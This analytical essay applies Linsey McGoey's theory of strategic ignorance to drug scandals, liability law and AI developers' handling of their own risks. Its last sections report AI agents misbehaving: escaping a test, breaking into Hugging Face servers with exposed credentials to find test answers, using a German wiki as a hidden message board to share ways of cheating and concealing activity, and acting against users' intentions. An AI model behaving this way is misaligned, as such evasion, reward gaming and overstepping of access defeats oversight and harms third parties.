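# Linsey McGoey's theory of strategic ignorance and what AI companies know about their risks

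## What McGoey means by strategic ignorance

Strategic ignorance is a sociological concept for the ways people and organisations benefit from gaps in knowledge. Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, introduced the phrase to her discipline in 2007. In an interview with the magazine New Humanist, she defines it as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. McGoey thinks organisations are often no better off knowing more, contrary to what most people assume. In her view, a company or ministry can do better by leaving something unexamined, or by persuading everybody else that nobody could have found it out.

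### The Ketek trial

In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), McGoey develops the argument through the US licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. Early fears about its effects on the liver led the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, to ask for more safety data. The manufacturer, Aventis (later Sanofi-Aventis), had a contractor called PPD run a trial, Study 3014, between November 2001 and March 2002 (Outsourcing-Pharma, *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'*, 2007). Some of the data were fraudulent. One of the trial's doctors, Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell, was sentenced to nearly five years for the fraud, according to a letter from the Senate Finance Committee (2006).

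Ann Marie Cisneros, who had worked for PPD, testified to Congress that both PPD and the manufacturer knew of discrepancies in the data and took no action. She had raised concerns about Campbell, including the likelihood of forged consent forms, in a teleconference with the manufacturer, and she said they were ignored. The manufacturer's spokeswoman, quoted on the blog Health Care Renewal (2007), said the company knew of "deviations" at Campbell's site but did not know that they amounted to fraud until the FDA investigated.

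An FDA investigator, Douglas Loveland, later took a position between these two. MM+M's *Investigator to Congress Ketek data was known to be fraudulent* (2008) reports his view that there were so many "red flags" that Aventis should have known, though he stopped short of saying that it did. Health Care Renewal's *Catastrophic failure more on Ketek* (2008) reports that another agent, Robert West, had asked in 2002 for permission to investigate whether Aventis knew, and testified that senior FDA officials blocked the request.

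Whatever Aventis actually knew, the word "deviations" was useful to it, because a company can submit the results of a trial in which it has noticed deviations but can hardly do so once it has established fraud. After the fraud became public, the distinction between noticing deviations and establishing fraud also served as a defence.

The FDA's part looks more like concealment than avoidance, because its staff knew about problems with the study's data and kept them from the agency's advisory committee. An internal memorandum of March 2004 reported "multiple instances of fraud" in the study and gave no assurance about the data from any of its sites, according to *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from Senator Grassley's office. The FDA approved Ketek that year while a criminal investigation was still open, and reports of liver damage, some of it fatal, followed in January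 2006, according to FDAnews' *Ketek Case Shows FDA Actions, Ultimate Impact of Falsified Data* (2010). FDA officials answered that they had not relied on the study to approve the drug. Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence* summarises their explanation for not telling the committee, which was that doing so could have compromised the investigation.

McGoey concludes that physicians, regulators and manufacturers "often battle over who can attest to the least knowledge" of a drug's safety and efficacy. In the same paper she discusses a scandal at the French bank Société Générale, where senior managers worked to show that they had known nothing of a subordinate's actions. Foresight was of little use to them by then. "What mattered most was the ability to insist such detection was impossible", she writes, in a passage quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015). Experts can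 help support such a claim, because if the people best placed to know something did not know it, then it seems that nobody could have, and their ignorance excuses everyone below them. McGoey calls such experts "knowledge alibis".

She also argues that strategic ignorance requires some knowledge. An organisation must sense which questions would cause trouble before it can avoid them, and she calls that sense "negative knowledge". This matters for any later argument about blame because strategic ignorance normally starts from a suspicion, unlike the ignorance of someone who has never had reason to suspect anything.

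### Ignorance as a resource

In *Strategic unknowns* (2012), McGoey argues that ignorance is a resource people can cultivate and use, and that more knowledge does not automatically bring more power. One of her examples, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, is threat prediction, where forecasters benefit whether or not they are right. If the threat never appears, they can take credit for deterring it. If it does appear, they can claim foresight. If a different threat appears, the authorities can ask for more money to remedy their earlier ignorance.

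In *Rationalities of ignorance*, Davies and McGoey (2012) use the 2008 financial crisis to describe ignorance as both a commodity and an "institutional alibi" for people in finance. During the boom, silence about unsettling facts let profitable trades continue. Afterwards, the same people pointed to that silence as proof that the risks had been too hard to see.

McGoey argues that people without power can also exploit unknowns. Brian Rappert, who studied the campaign for a treaty against cluster bombs, gave an example at a 2009 workshop she convened at Oxford. According to the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society's report *Strategic unknowns*, supporters of a ban pointed out how little their opponents knew about the weapons' humanitarian effects and argued that this ignorance called for precaution. At the same workshop, Noortje Marres warned against treating these ideas as very new,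 because philosophers have discussed the value of ignorance since Plato and Aristotle. McGoey credits the sociologists Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin, who in 1949 listed functions of ignorance, including preserving privilege and keeping competition fair.

### What *The Unknowers* adds

The papers explain why an organisation might want to remain ignorant, and McGoey's book *The Unknowers* (2019) tries to explain why organisations so often get away with it. In *Oracles, ignorance and expertise*, a review of the book, Arnold quotes a definition of strategic ignorance: people use unknowns defensively, to avoid liability for past actions, and create or magnify them offensively, to win support for future plans.

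McGoey then distinguishes micro-ignorance, a single act of ignoring, from macro-ignorance, the lasting collective blind spot that such acts build up into. Macro-ignorance in turn makes the next act of ignoring easier. In her example, Tony Blair, as prime minister, pressed the attorney general to halt an investigation into bribery at BAE Systems, the British defence company. Halting it was micro-ignorance. With no finding on record, it became a little easier to believe that Western governments are less corrupt than those of poor countries, a belief McGoey counts as macro-ignorance.

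In McGoey's theory, an ignorance alibi is a claim not to have known, which the speaker uses to escape responsibility. Oracular power is the ability to shape what others accept as known and unknown. An alibi depends on this power, because a claim not to have known does little to excuse the speaker if the audience thinks the speaker should have known.

McGoey's account of News International, the British newspaper group whose journalists hacked the phones of politicians and other prominent people, best shows how the parts of her theory connect. As Arnold retells it, the responsible regulator learned of illegal activity at the *News of the World* and chose not to investigate the most severe allegations. It lacked the money and staff to take on a company of that size, and it feared for its own survival. Macro-ignorance, here the belief that markets regulate themselves, helped cause these acts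 of micro-ignorance by keeping the regulator small. When the scandal broke in 2011, Rupert Murdoch, who headed the company, said he had known nothing of the crimes. A proper investigation by the regulator would have left a record to test that statement against. McGoey's case is strong on the regulator, which decided not to look, but weaker on Murdoch, because the fact that he benefited from not knowing doesn't show that he chose not to know.

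In principle, courts can reject the alibi of ignorance under the "ostrich instruction", which holds that deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal acts is no defence. McGoey, however, points to the poor record of US authorities in prosecuting white-collar crime. She sees Enron, the American energy company whose executives were convicted although their direct part in the fraud was unclear, as a fairly isolated case, though people often cite it as proof that willful ignorance does not work.

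### Neighbouring theories

Psychologists and behavioural economists also write about strategic ignorance, but they usually mean one person's avoidance of unwelcome facts. The economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti modelled this in 2000, as Ribbonfarm explains. In a survey they use, people put the chance of getting lung cancer from smoking at about 43% on average, while the US Surgeon General's estimate was between 5% and 10%. Suppose a person suspects that the true figure is lower but never looks it up. If she did, each of her future selves might decide that one more cigarette was worth the risk, and together they would smoke more than she now wants. Staying ignorant helps her prevent this. It works without fooling anyone else or involving an institution, whereas nearly all of McGoey's cases need an audience and depend on who has the standing to convince it.

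Agnotology, the study of how ignorance is produced, is closer to McGoey's theory. In *Agnotology*, Proctor (2008) lists causes of ignorance including neglect, unquestioned tradition, secrecy and the destruction of documents. In Fernández Pinto's summary, he distinguishes ignorance as a native state (a void that research has yet to fill), as a by-product of what scientists choose to study, and as a deliberate ploy. McGoey's subject overlaps mostly with the last of these. Her approach differs largely in emphasis, because she focuses on who can use a gap in knowledge, while agnotologists focus on where it came from. She can therefore treat an accidental gap as strategic once somebody exploits it.

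McGoey's term covers both the company that conceals a risk and the company that avoids learning of one, so anyone who wants to say which of the two happened needs more precise terms. She does distinguish her subject from secrecy. "Secrecy hides; strategic ignorance creates", she writes in *The Unknowers*, meaning that it creates plausible reasons for thinking there is no problem to look into. Yet in the New Humanist interview, her first examples of strategic ignorance are the tactics of Monsanto and ExxonMobil "to hide evidence of environmental harm", which is secrecy in the ordinary sense.

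### The problem of motive

The main objection to the theory is that motive is hard to prove, and without motive the theory can explain nearly anything. Every organisation fails to look into most things, and some of those failures will turn out to be convenient. McGoey concedes much of this. She calls strategic ignorance "difficult to measure or to prove" in *Making a buck in a blind man's world* (2012), and adds in the later interview that nobody ever detects its most successful examples.

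That concession weakens the theory in two ways. The only known cases are those in which the strategy failed, so counting them can't show how common it is. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a company whose files show no trace of deliberate ignorance may be innocent or may have practiced it successfully.

Other scholars doubt that ignorance in organisations is usually strategic. Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, decline to treat an organisation as a single actor with one intention. They describe employees who do not ask because the matter is someone else's job or because asking is bad for a career, and whose willingness to know depends on who they are with. Paul and Haddad (2019), in *Beyond evidence versus truthiness*, describe how Austria's regions either did not collect individual vaccination records or did not share them,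 which made the national programme hard to evaluate. Officials said that a central register would cost too much. The lack of data also spared everyone an awkward evaluation. Paul and Haddad call this "convenient uncertainty" and count it as a type of strategic ignorance, even though they could find no intention to stay ignorant.

Reviewers of *The Unknowers* were similarly divided. Shaw (2021) found the book "stimulating and provocative" and useful for community work. Arnold thought it strongest on concrete scandals, but complained that it blurs the line between intentional and unintentional ignorance and that its talk of elites risks suggesting a group that can arrange knowledge to suit itself.

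The theory is strongest where someone made an identifiable decision not to look, or to stop someone else from looking. The halted BAE inquiry is one example, and the blocked request in the Ketek case is another if West's testimony is right. If an organisation benefited from ignorance, that is a reason to search for such a decision, but it is poor evidence that anyone made one.

### Four situations that look alike

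McGoey does not appear to have applied the theory to AI companies, but others have begun to. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, for example, gave a talk in 2026 on AI and agnotology, which the post *When the black box problem becomes the default message* discusses. With AI companies, as with drug companies, an outsider typically sees only that no finding is public and that the company says it was unaware of a problem. At least four different histories could explain this.

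- The company did not investigate. Nobody there has the answer, and the only trace may be a study that someone proposed and a manager turned down. McGoey, in *Power, Ignorance and the New Philanthropic Enlightenment* (2020), gives a governmental version: early in the Covid-19 pandemic Britain and the United States tested few people, found few infections, and presented the low numbers as success.
- The company investigated and kept the result. Here a document or at least a witness exists, and a leak or a court order can bring it out. If Cisneros was right about what Aventis knew, Ketek belongs here.
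- The company stopped others from investigating. It may or may not know the answer itself. The evidence lies largely with the people it turned away, who can say what they asked for and who refused.
- Nobody could yet know, because the methods did not exist or the harm had not had time to appear. Then the statement that the company could not have known is simply true. The way to check it is to ask what other people working on the same problem were able to establish at the time, with comparable access and money.

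A company can also move from one of these to another. In *Hopeful Ignorance*, McGoey observes that people who pretend not to see something for long enough end up really not knowing it. Their denial may be sincere by the time anyone questions them, so the important evidence is what they had reason to suspect when they first looked away.

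## The case that liability law rewards AI developers for not knowing

Liability law gives a company that fears lawsuits one possible reason not to research the dangers of its product. In the United States, people harmed by a product can sue its maker under tort law, which makes wrongdoers pay for injuries they cause. The most general claim is negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, judged partly by what it should have foreseen. The company's own research into the product's dangers can help the injured person win.

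Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) applies this argument to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the article defends negligence as the main legal check on these companies. But Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well, such as AI systems that evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. He finds this especially troubling because these few companies hold the leading expertise and technology, so it is doubtful that anyone else can investigate the risks if they don't. He concludes that developers also need regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

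### How a study becomes evidence

Suppose a developer's researchers write a memo about their finding that long conversations with its chatbot deepen some users' delusions. Later a user comes to harm and the family sues. The family must prove that the chatbot can cause this kind of harm. The memo helps them do that, and they may be unable to without it. It also shows that the company foresaw the harm, so releasing the chatbot without a safeguard looks careless. The memo may also expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as a punishment. One ground for these is conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk, which is much harder to prove if the company never identified the risk.

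Ramakrishnan calls such a record "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". He adds that bad findings also hurt a company's reputation, so developers would have some incentive not to know even without lawsuits. Makers of cars and chemicals face regulators who can demand tests or disclosure, and he writes that AI has no such regime. That is a little too strong, since he also cites new California and New York statutes that require frontier developers to have safety protocols.

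Wagner, a law professor, made this argument about chemicals that may cause cancer decades after exposure in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A victim can't win a lawsuit without scientific research linking the product to the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, partly because trade-secret law often lets it keep the product's composition secret. If it does none, the victim usually has no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

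The other half of her argument is that manufacturers face a "penalty for knowledge". Some states protect a manufacturer whose testing matched the best science of its day. But plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and a jury may decide the testing fell slightly short. The manufacturer then loses its protection, and the plaintiff can use the manufacturer's own adverse findings against it.

Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for over 80% of chemicals in commerce. That figure doesn't show how much of the ignorance liability law caused, because testing is expensive and Wagner also blames markets and weak regulation.

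Wagner separates uncertainty that science can't resolve from uncertainty that persists because nobody paid for the work. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million, for example, an experimenter would need about six million rodents. No one can fairly blame a manufacturer for skipping that study. She objects that courts make victims bear the burden of basic, affordable tests as well.

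Her argument applies only partly to AI, because she limits it to slow, hidden harms whose cause is difficult to trace. Harm from a chatbot can be easier to trace, since a family can often read what it told their child. Ramakrishnan's example, a cyberattack, is more like harm from chemicals. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run it, victims of an attack will struggle to prove that the attacker used that model. If the attacker had used it through the developer's own servers, there could be logs. Requiring proof of causation therefore rewards the riskier kind of release, which leaves less evidence.

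### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. A test costs $5m and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw costs $40m, and leaving it causes $200m of expected harm. Testing, and fixing any flaw found, therefore costs $9m on average ($5m plus a tenth of $40m), while not testing costs society an average of $20m (a tenth of $200m).

| Choice | Average cost to society | Cost to a firm that always pays for the harm | Cost to a firm successfully sued 30% of the time |
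|---|---|---|---|
| Test and fix any flaw | $9m | $9m | $9m |
| Do not test | $20m | $20m | $6m |
| Test but leave any flaw | $25m | $25m | $11m |

A firm that always pays will test, but one that pays only 30% of the time won't unless that share rises above 45%.

The second firm wouldn't knowingly sell a flawed product. If it found the flaw, it would spend $40m on the fix to avoid $60m in expected damages. It is therefore better off never finding the flaw, even though it has nothing to hide.

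In the table, the firm skips the test because it pays for too little of the harm, not because knowledge itself is penalised. Wagner's penalty gives it a further reason not to test. Suppose the product is already in use and, if flawed, has already caused $50m of harm, of which victims recover 30% without a company study and 80% with one. Testing then adds $2.5m to the firm's expected bill (a tenth of half of $50m), and its advantage from not testing grows from $3m to $5.5m.

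The example assumes that courts are no harder on a firm for having failed to test. Many lawyers would reject that assumption.

### What the law says about deliberate ignorance

McGoey's "ostrich instruction" is another name for the legal doctrine of willful blindness. The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test for it in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, met both conditions. It copied an SEB fryer that it had bought abroad, where the product carried no US patent markings, then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Court rejected a lower court's looser standard, deliberate indifference to a known risk.

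The firm in the example would probably not be found willfully blind. A 10% chance is hardly a high probability, and leaving a test out of the budget may not count as a deliberate action. The finding would be more likely against a manager who strongly suspected a particular flaw and cancelled the study that would confirm it.

However, most injury suits don't require proof that the defendant knew of the risk. A defendant is negligent if it should have known of a risk and didn't, so ignorance is no defence when a reasonable company would have looked. Manufacturers also have a duty to test, as a federal appeals court said in Borel v. Fibreboard (1973), an early asbestos case. Wagner cites California rulings that counted long-term animal studies and follow-up studies after complaints as part of state-of-the-art testing.

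Ramakrishnan agrees that ignorance is a poor excuse in court. He expects a developer to lose if it argues that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour, and thinks the argument might invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried it in such a case. Developers point to their precautions instead. In Raine v. OpenAI, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI answered that its model GPT-4o had passed state-of-the-art tests concerning users' mental health. Good records protect a careful developer in this way, which gives its lawyers an argument for spending money on testing. Lawfare notes that courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer takes a legal risk if it skips a test that its rivals run.

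These replies are strong for familiar risks but weaker for the new risks that worry Ramakrishnan, because a danger that nobody has studied has no customary test. A plaintiff who blames a missing test must also show that running it would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax that requirement. In one federal case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Rulings like this would raise the 30% in the example, but it is hard to say whether they would raise it past 45%, because suits against AI developers are still new.

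### Would strict liability help?

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The economist Steven Shavell found in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that this rule leads companies to learn as much about their risks as is best for society, a result Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. A company that must pay for all the harm wants to know which precautions are worth buying, like the firm in the table that always pays. Shavell found that under negligence the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider a company's decision to become informed or only its level of care.

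Wagner objects that Shavell assumes victims can get their evidence from somewhere other than the manufacturer. If they can't, strict liability still protects manufacturers that stay ignorant, because victims have to prove causation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that a company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at an average price, while one that finds out may have to pay the price for a dangerous product. A cautious company may therefore prefer not to know, even when the information is free.

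The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is the main advocate of strict liability for AI in this debate. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil expects courts in negligence cases to ask only whether a developer used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that only strict liability would push companies to look for new ways to reduce risk.

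Weil would also have courts award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2bn, so each victim would receive another $20m. Courts now generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement. Developers would then be penalized less for knowing about a risk, because the award would depend on the risk they created and much less on evidence from their files that they knew about it.

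Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Juries would still award higher damages against a company that knew of a danger, unless legislators abolished punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, and he thinks the drawbacks of abolishing them would be too great. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, for example, would make frontier developers strictly liable but leave existing negligence claims in place, so evidence of fault would keep much of its value to plaintiffs.

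His second doubt is that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to a company, because a plaintiff has to prove little else. Under current law, a court could at least find a developer negligent for releasing its weights to avoid leaving logs, and strict liability removes that deterrent.

He also worries about bankruptcy. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. It also gains little from researching how bad the disaster would be. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer if it had taken extra care.

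Much of this disagreement depends on why the firm in the example pays only 30% of the time. Strict liability would help a great deal if victims lose because they can't prove carelessness, but very little if they lose because they can't show which model harmed them. Weil's case therefore looks stronger for chatbots that keep records of their conversations, and Ramakrishnan's for openly released models and for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan concludes that strict liability makes the incentive worse in one respect and better in another. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner proposes changing the duty itself, through liability rules that make corporations investigate what they deliberately do not know.

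### From tobacco to Meta

Tobacco is the best-known precedent, and it involved both hiding knowledge and avoiding it. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a US federal judge, found that the major cigarette companies had suppressed research on smoking and health, and that they had an understanding not to do certain biological research in their own laboratories.

A more recent dispute concerns Meta's virtual reality products, not its AI models. Six current and former researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, described their claims in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*. He says that after Frances Haugen, another Meta employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021, company lawyers began reviewing and editing the results of nearly every research report he published.

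Sattizahn says lawyers often told him that whole studies could not go ahead because having the knowledge would be "risky" for Meta. They had other studies changed to collect less incriminating data, ruled out some analyses, and decided who inside the company could see the findings. When researchers objected, he says, lawyers warned them of "negative outcomes". He and his colleagues believed the purpose was deniability.

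Meta denies this. It said its lawyers did not approve or reject research projects and never edited results. A spokeswoman called the disclosure "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Meta also said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that the six had done many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they describe, and had never alleged a complete ban.

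The figure of 180 shows that Meta had not given up safety research, but it doesn't show which proposals lawyers turned down or what they removed from the studies that went ahead. The rejected proposals would be more informative than the number of approved ones.

The allegations also include both avoidance and concealment. Wagner's theory predicts avoidance, such as refusing a study because the answer would be risky, whereas editing a finding is concealment. In another incident, researchers interviewed a mother about sexual harm to a child under 13, and Meta erased the data. Meta said privacy law requires it to delete information collected from young children without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn replies that the researchers never interviewed the child or gathered identifying details, and that the mother had consented. If he is right, Meta destroyed knowledge it already had.

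Similar claims have been made about Meta's social media products. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that unredacted court documents show the company rebuffing internal efforts to study the effects of social media on teenagers' health. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified against the company in a trial in Oakland over social media addiction. He said that its culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*. A day later, Euronews ran the headline *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* (2026). That accuses Meta of ignoring a known risk, so it gives little support to the idea that Meta avoided knowledge. Meta had reached a settlement by 27 August, and Sattizahn discussed it on NPR with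 Martínez (2026), in *Former Meta employee on company's settlement*. The settlement does not establish whether Sattizahn or Meta is right about the lawyers.

If Sattizahn's dates are right, a leak of internal research made the company warier of doing more research. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that disclosure can make knowledge harmful to the company that holds it, though public embarrassment may have mattered as much as fear of lawsuits.

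### What knowledge costs AI companies now

AI companies have begun to face similar costs. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs. A company that investigates its incidents thoroughly has more to hand over than one that keeps poor records, although poor records could also look bad to a regulator.

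On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The plaintiffs would have had less to quote if those leaders had kept quiet about the danger.

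## Whether AI companies limit research into their risks

Frontier AI developers seem to fit McGoey's theory poorly, because they pay researchers to look for dangers in their own products and publish much of what those researchers find. They usually release each new model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what went wrong. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI reported that the model is harder to monitor, so people will have more trouble catching it when it misbehaves. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two other whistleblower advocates criticize OpenAI for releasing the model anyway. Their criticism may be fair, but it concerns recklessness rather than ignorance, since OpenAI tested for the problem and published the bad result.

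The companies also let some outsiders study their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information for a report it published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. Company leaders also warn publicly of catastrophe, and plaintiffs now quote those warnings against them.

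AI companies would do or allow very little of this research if fear of lawsuits governed everything they did. But the evidence covers only the questions that the companies chose to ask or allowed others to ask, and strategic ignorance concerns the other questions.

### What the critics argue

Alondra Nelson calls what AI companies do "algorithmic agnotology". In her abstract for an April 2026 Harvard lecture (*The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture*, 2026), she defines it as exploiting technical complexity to obscure accountability and making it seem natural that nobody can see into AI systems.

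Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. More research could settle, for example, whether a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier, but not exactly which words a model will produce next, because that choice is partly random. Nelson thinks companies blur this distinction, so that questions nobody has paid to answer look unanswerable. Wagner made nearly the same distinction for chemicals.

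Nelson works from company statements, media coverage and scholarly literature, which can show how companies talk about the unknown but are unlikely to show which studies a manager turned down. In McGoey's terms, Nelson describes oracular power more than a decision not to look. In an earlier lecture in Seattle, Nelson compared AI companies with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which sowed doubt among the public, according to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab’s Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI’s agnotology*.

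*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives’ public warnings of future catastrophe make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggest that only the makers of AI can control it. Kayser-Bril, writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decision-making, considers this a new strategy. US cigarette executives, by contrast, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the science directly. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the AI industry’s warning about extinction and, seconds later, praising its voluntary rules.

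This resembles McGoey's threat forecasters, who gain whether or not they are right. But Kayser-Bril cites no document showing that the executives meant to divert attention, and concedes that a secret agreement is unlikely. Executives who sincerely believed the warnings would have said the same things. Kayser-Bril also wrote that the warnings are based more on films like *The Terminator* than on facts, a claim that became harder to defend three months later, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. The argument can be checked only on whether companies neglect the harm done by products already in use.

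### Research on products in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and are by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. They found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release.

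They also searched titles and abstracts for words about high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and problems such as misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. About 4% of the company papers matched. Only six dealt with behavioural problems such as persuasion or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over both.

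Strauss and colleagues call the companies' secrecy about deployed products a rational response to "litigation risk and competitive pressure". They don't test that claim, and their figures give it little support. Universities don't sell chatbots or face such lawsuits, yet only 6% of their papers matched.

The companies fall furthest behind the universities on medicine and misinformation, not on the subjects that get them sued. Hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies came up in 24 of about 1,500 company papers and 28 of about 3,600 university papers, so the companies wrote about them at about twice the universities' rate. Both groups published almost nothing on copyright, the subject of nearly 30 lawsuits. These numbers are small and keyword searches are crude, but they don't show the pattern one would expect if lawyers were steering the research.

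Other explanations fit at least as well. University researchers can't easily study deployed products because the companies hold the logs. Strauss and colleagues point out that much safety research grew out of the view that the danger lies in the model itself, which gives the companies' researchers a sincere reason to study models in the laboratory.

The count also can't show whether a company never studied a harm or studied it and kept the result private, because it covers published papers and leaves out system cards. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. If so, some of the missing research exists inside the company, and trade secrecy is a better explanation than liability for why it wasn't published.

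### OpenAI's agent incidents

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, shows in unusual detail how knowledge travelled, or failed to travel, inside a developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

- In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
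- On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, after heavy activity by agents had knocked out an internal server. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed testing.
- Between 10 and 12 July, agents used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, looking for answers to a hacking test.
- Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

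As Koch stresses, OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But if OpenAI's dates are right, it did so a day after learning that its own models were responsible, which would mean it found out late rather than hid what it knew.

The worse failure came earlier, when OpenAI ran these tests without using software it already had for checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and it now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That goal justifies stopping the models from refusing dangerous requests, but it is a poor reason to leave them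 unmonitored, since a monitor that only reads need not affect the result.

None of this points to a legal motive. The May warning seems to have got lost because one part of the organisation didn't know what another had seen, as Alvesson and colleagues would expect. OpenAI also published the warning itself, which was legally risky. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says that hacking law depends on whether someone "knowingly" hacked. A lawyer trying to show that OpenAI knew what its agents could do would probably start with the warning from late May. The company may, however, have expected investigators to find out about it anyway.

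OpenAI's handling of an incident on a German website looks worse. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), agents began in May to use DseWiki, a site for programmers, as a message board. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, in which the agents swapped ways to cheat on tasks and hide their activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face. The public learned of it on 4 September because outside researchers had come across the edits in late August.

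If those two people are right, OpenAI had a result and kept it internal. The company replied that the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. This explains why the episode was missing from that report, but not why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere.

Reuters also reported that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more widely at what the company's agents had been doing. Four people said that others inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident "false". The allegation suggests avoidance and closely matches what Ramakrishnan predicts, but it comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters does not give the advisers' reasons. Lawyers might oppose a wider inquiry because they fear what it would find, or because they want to finish the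 first one.

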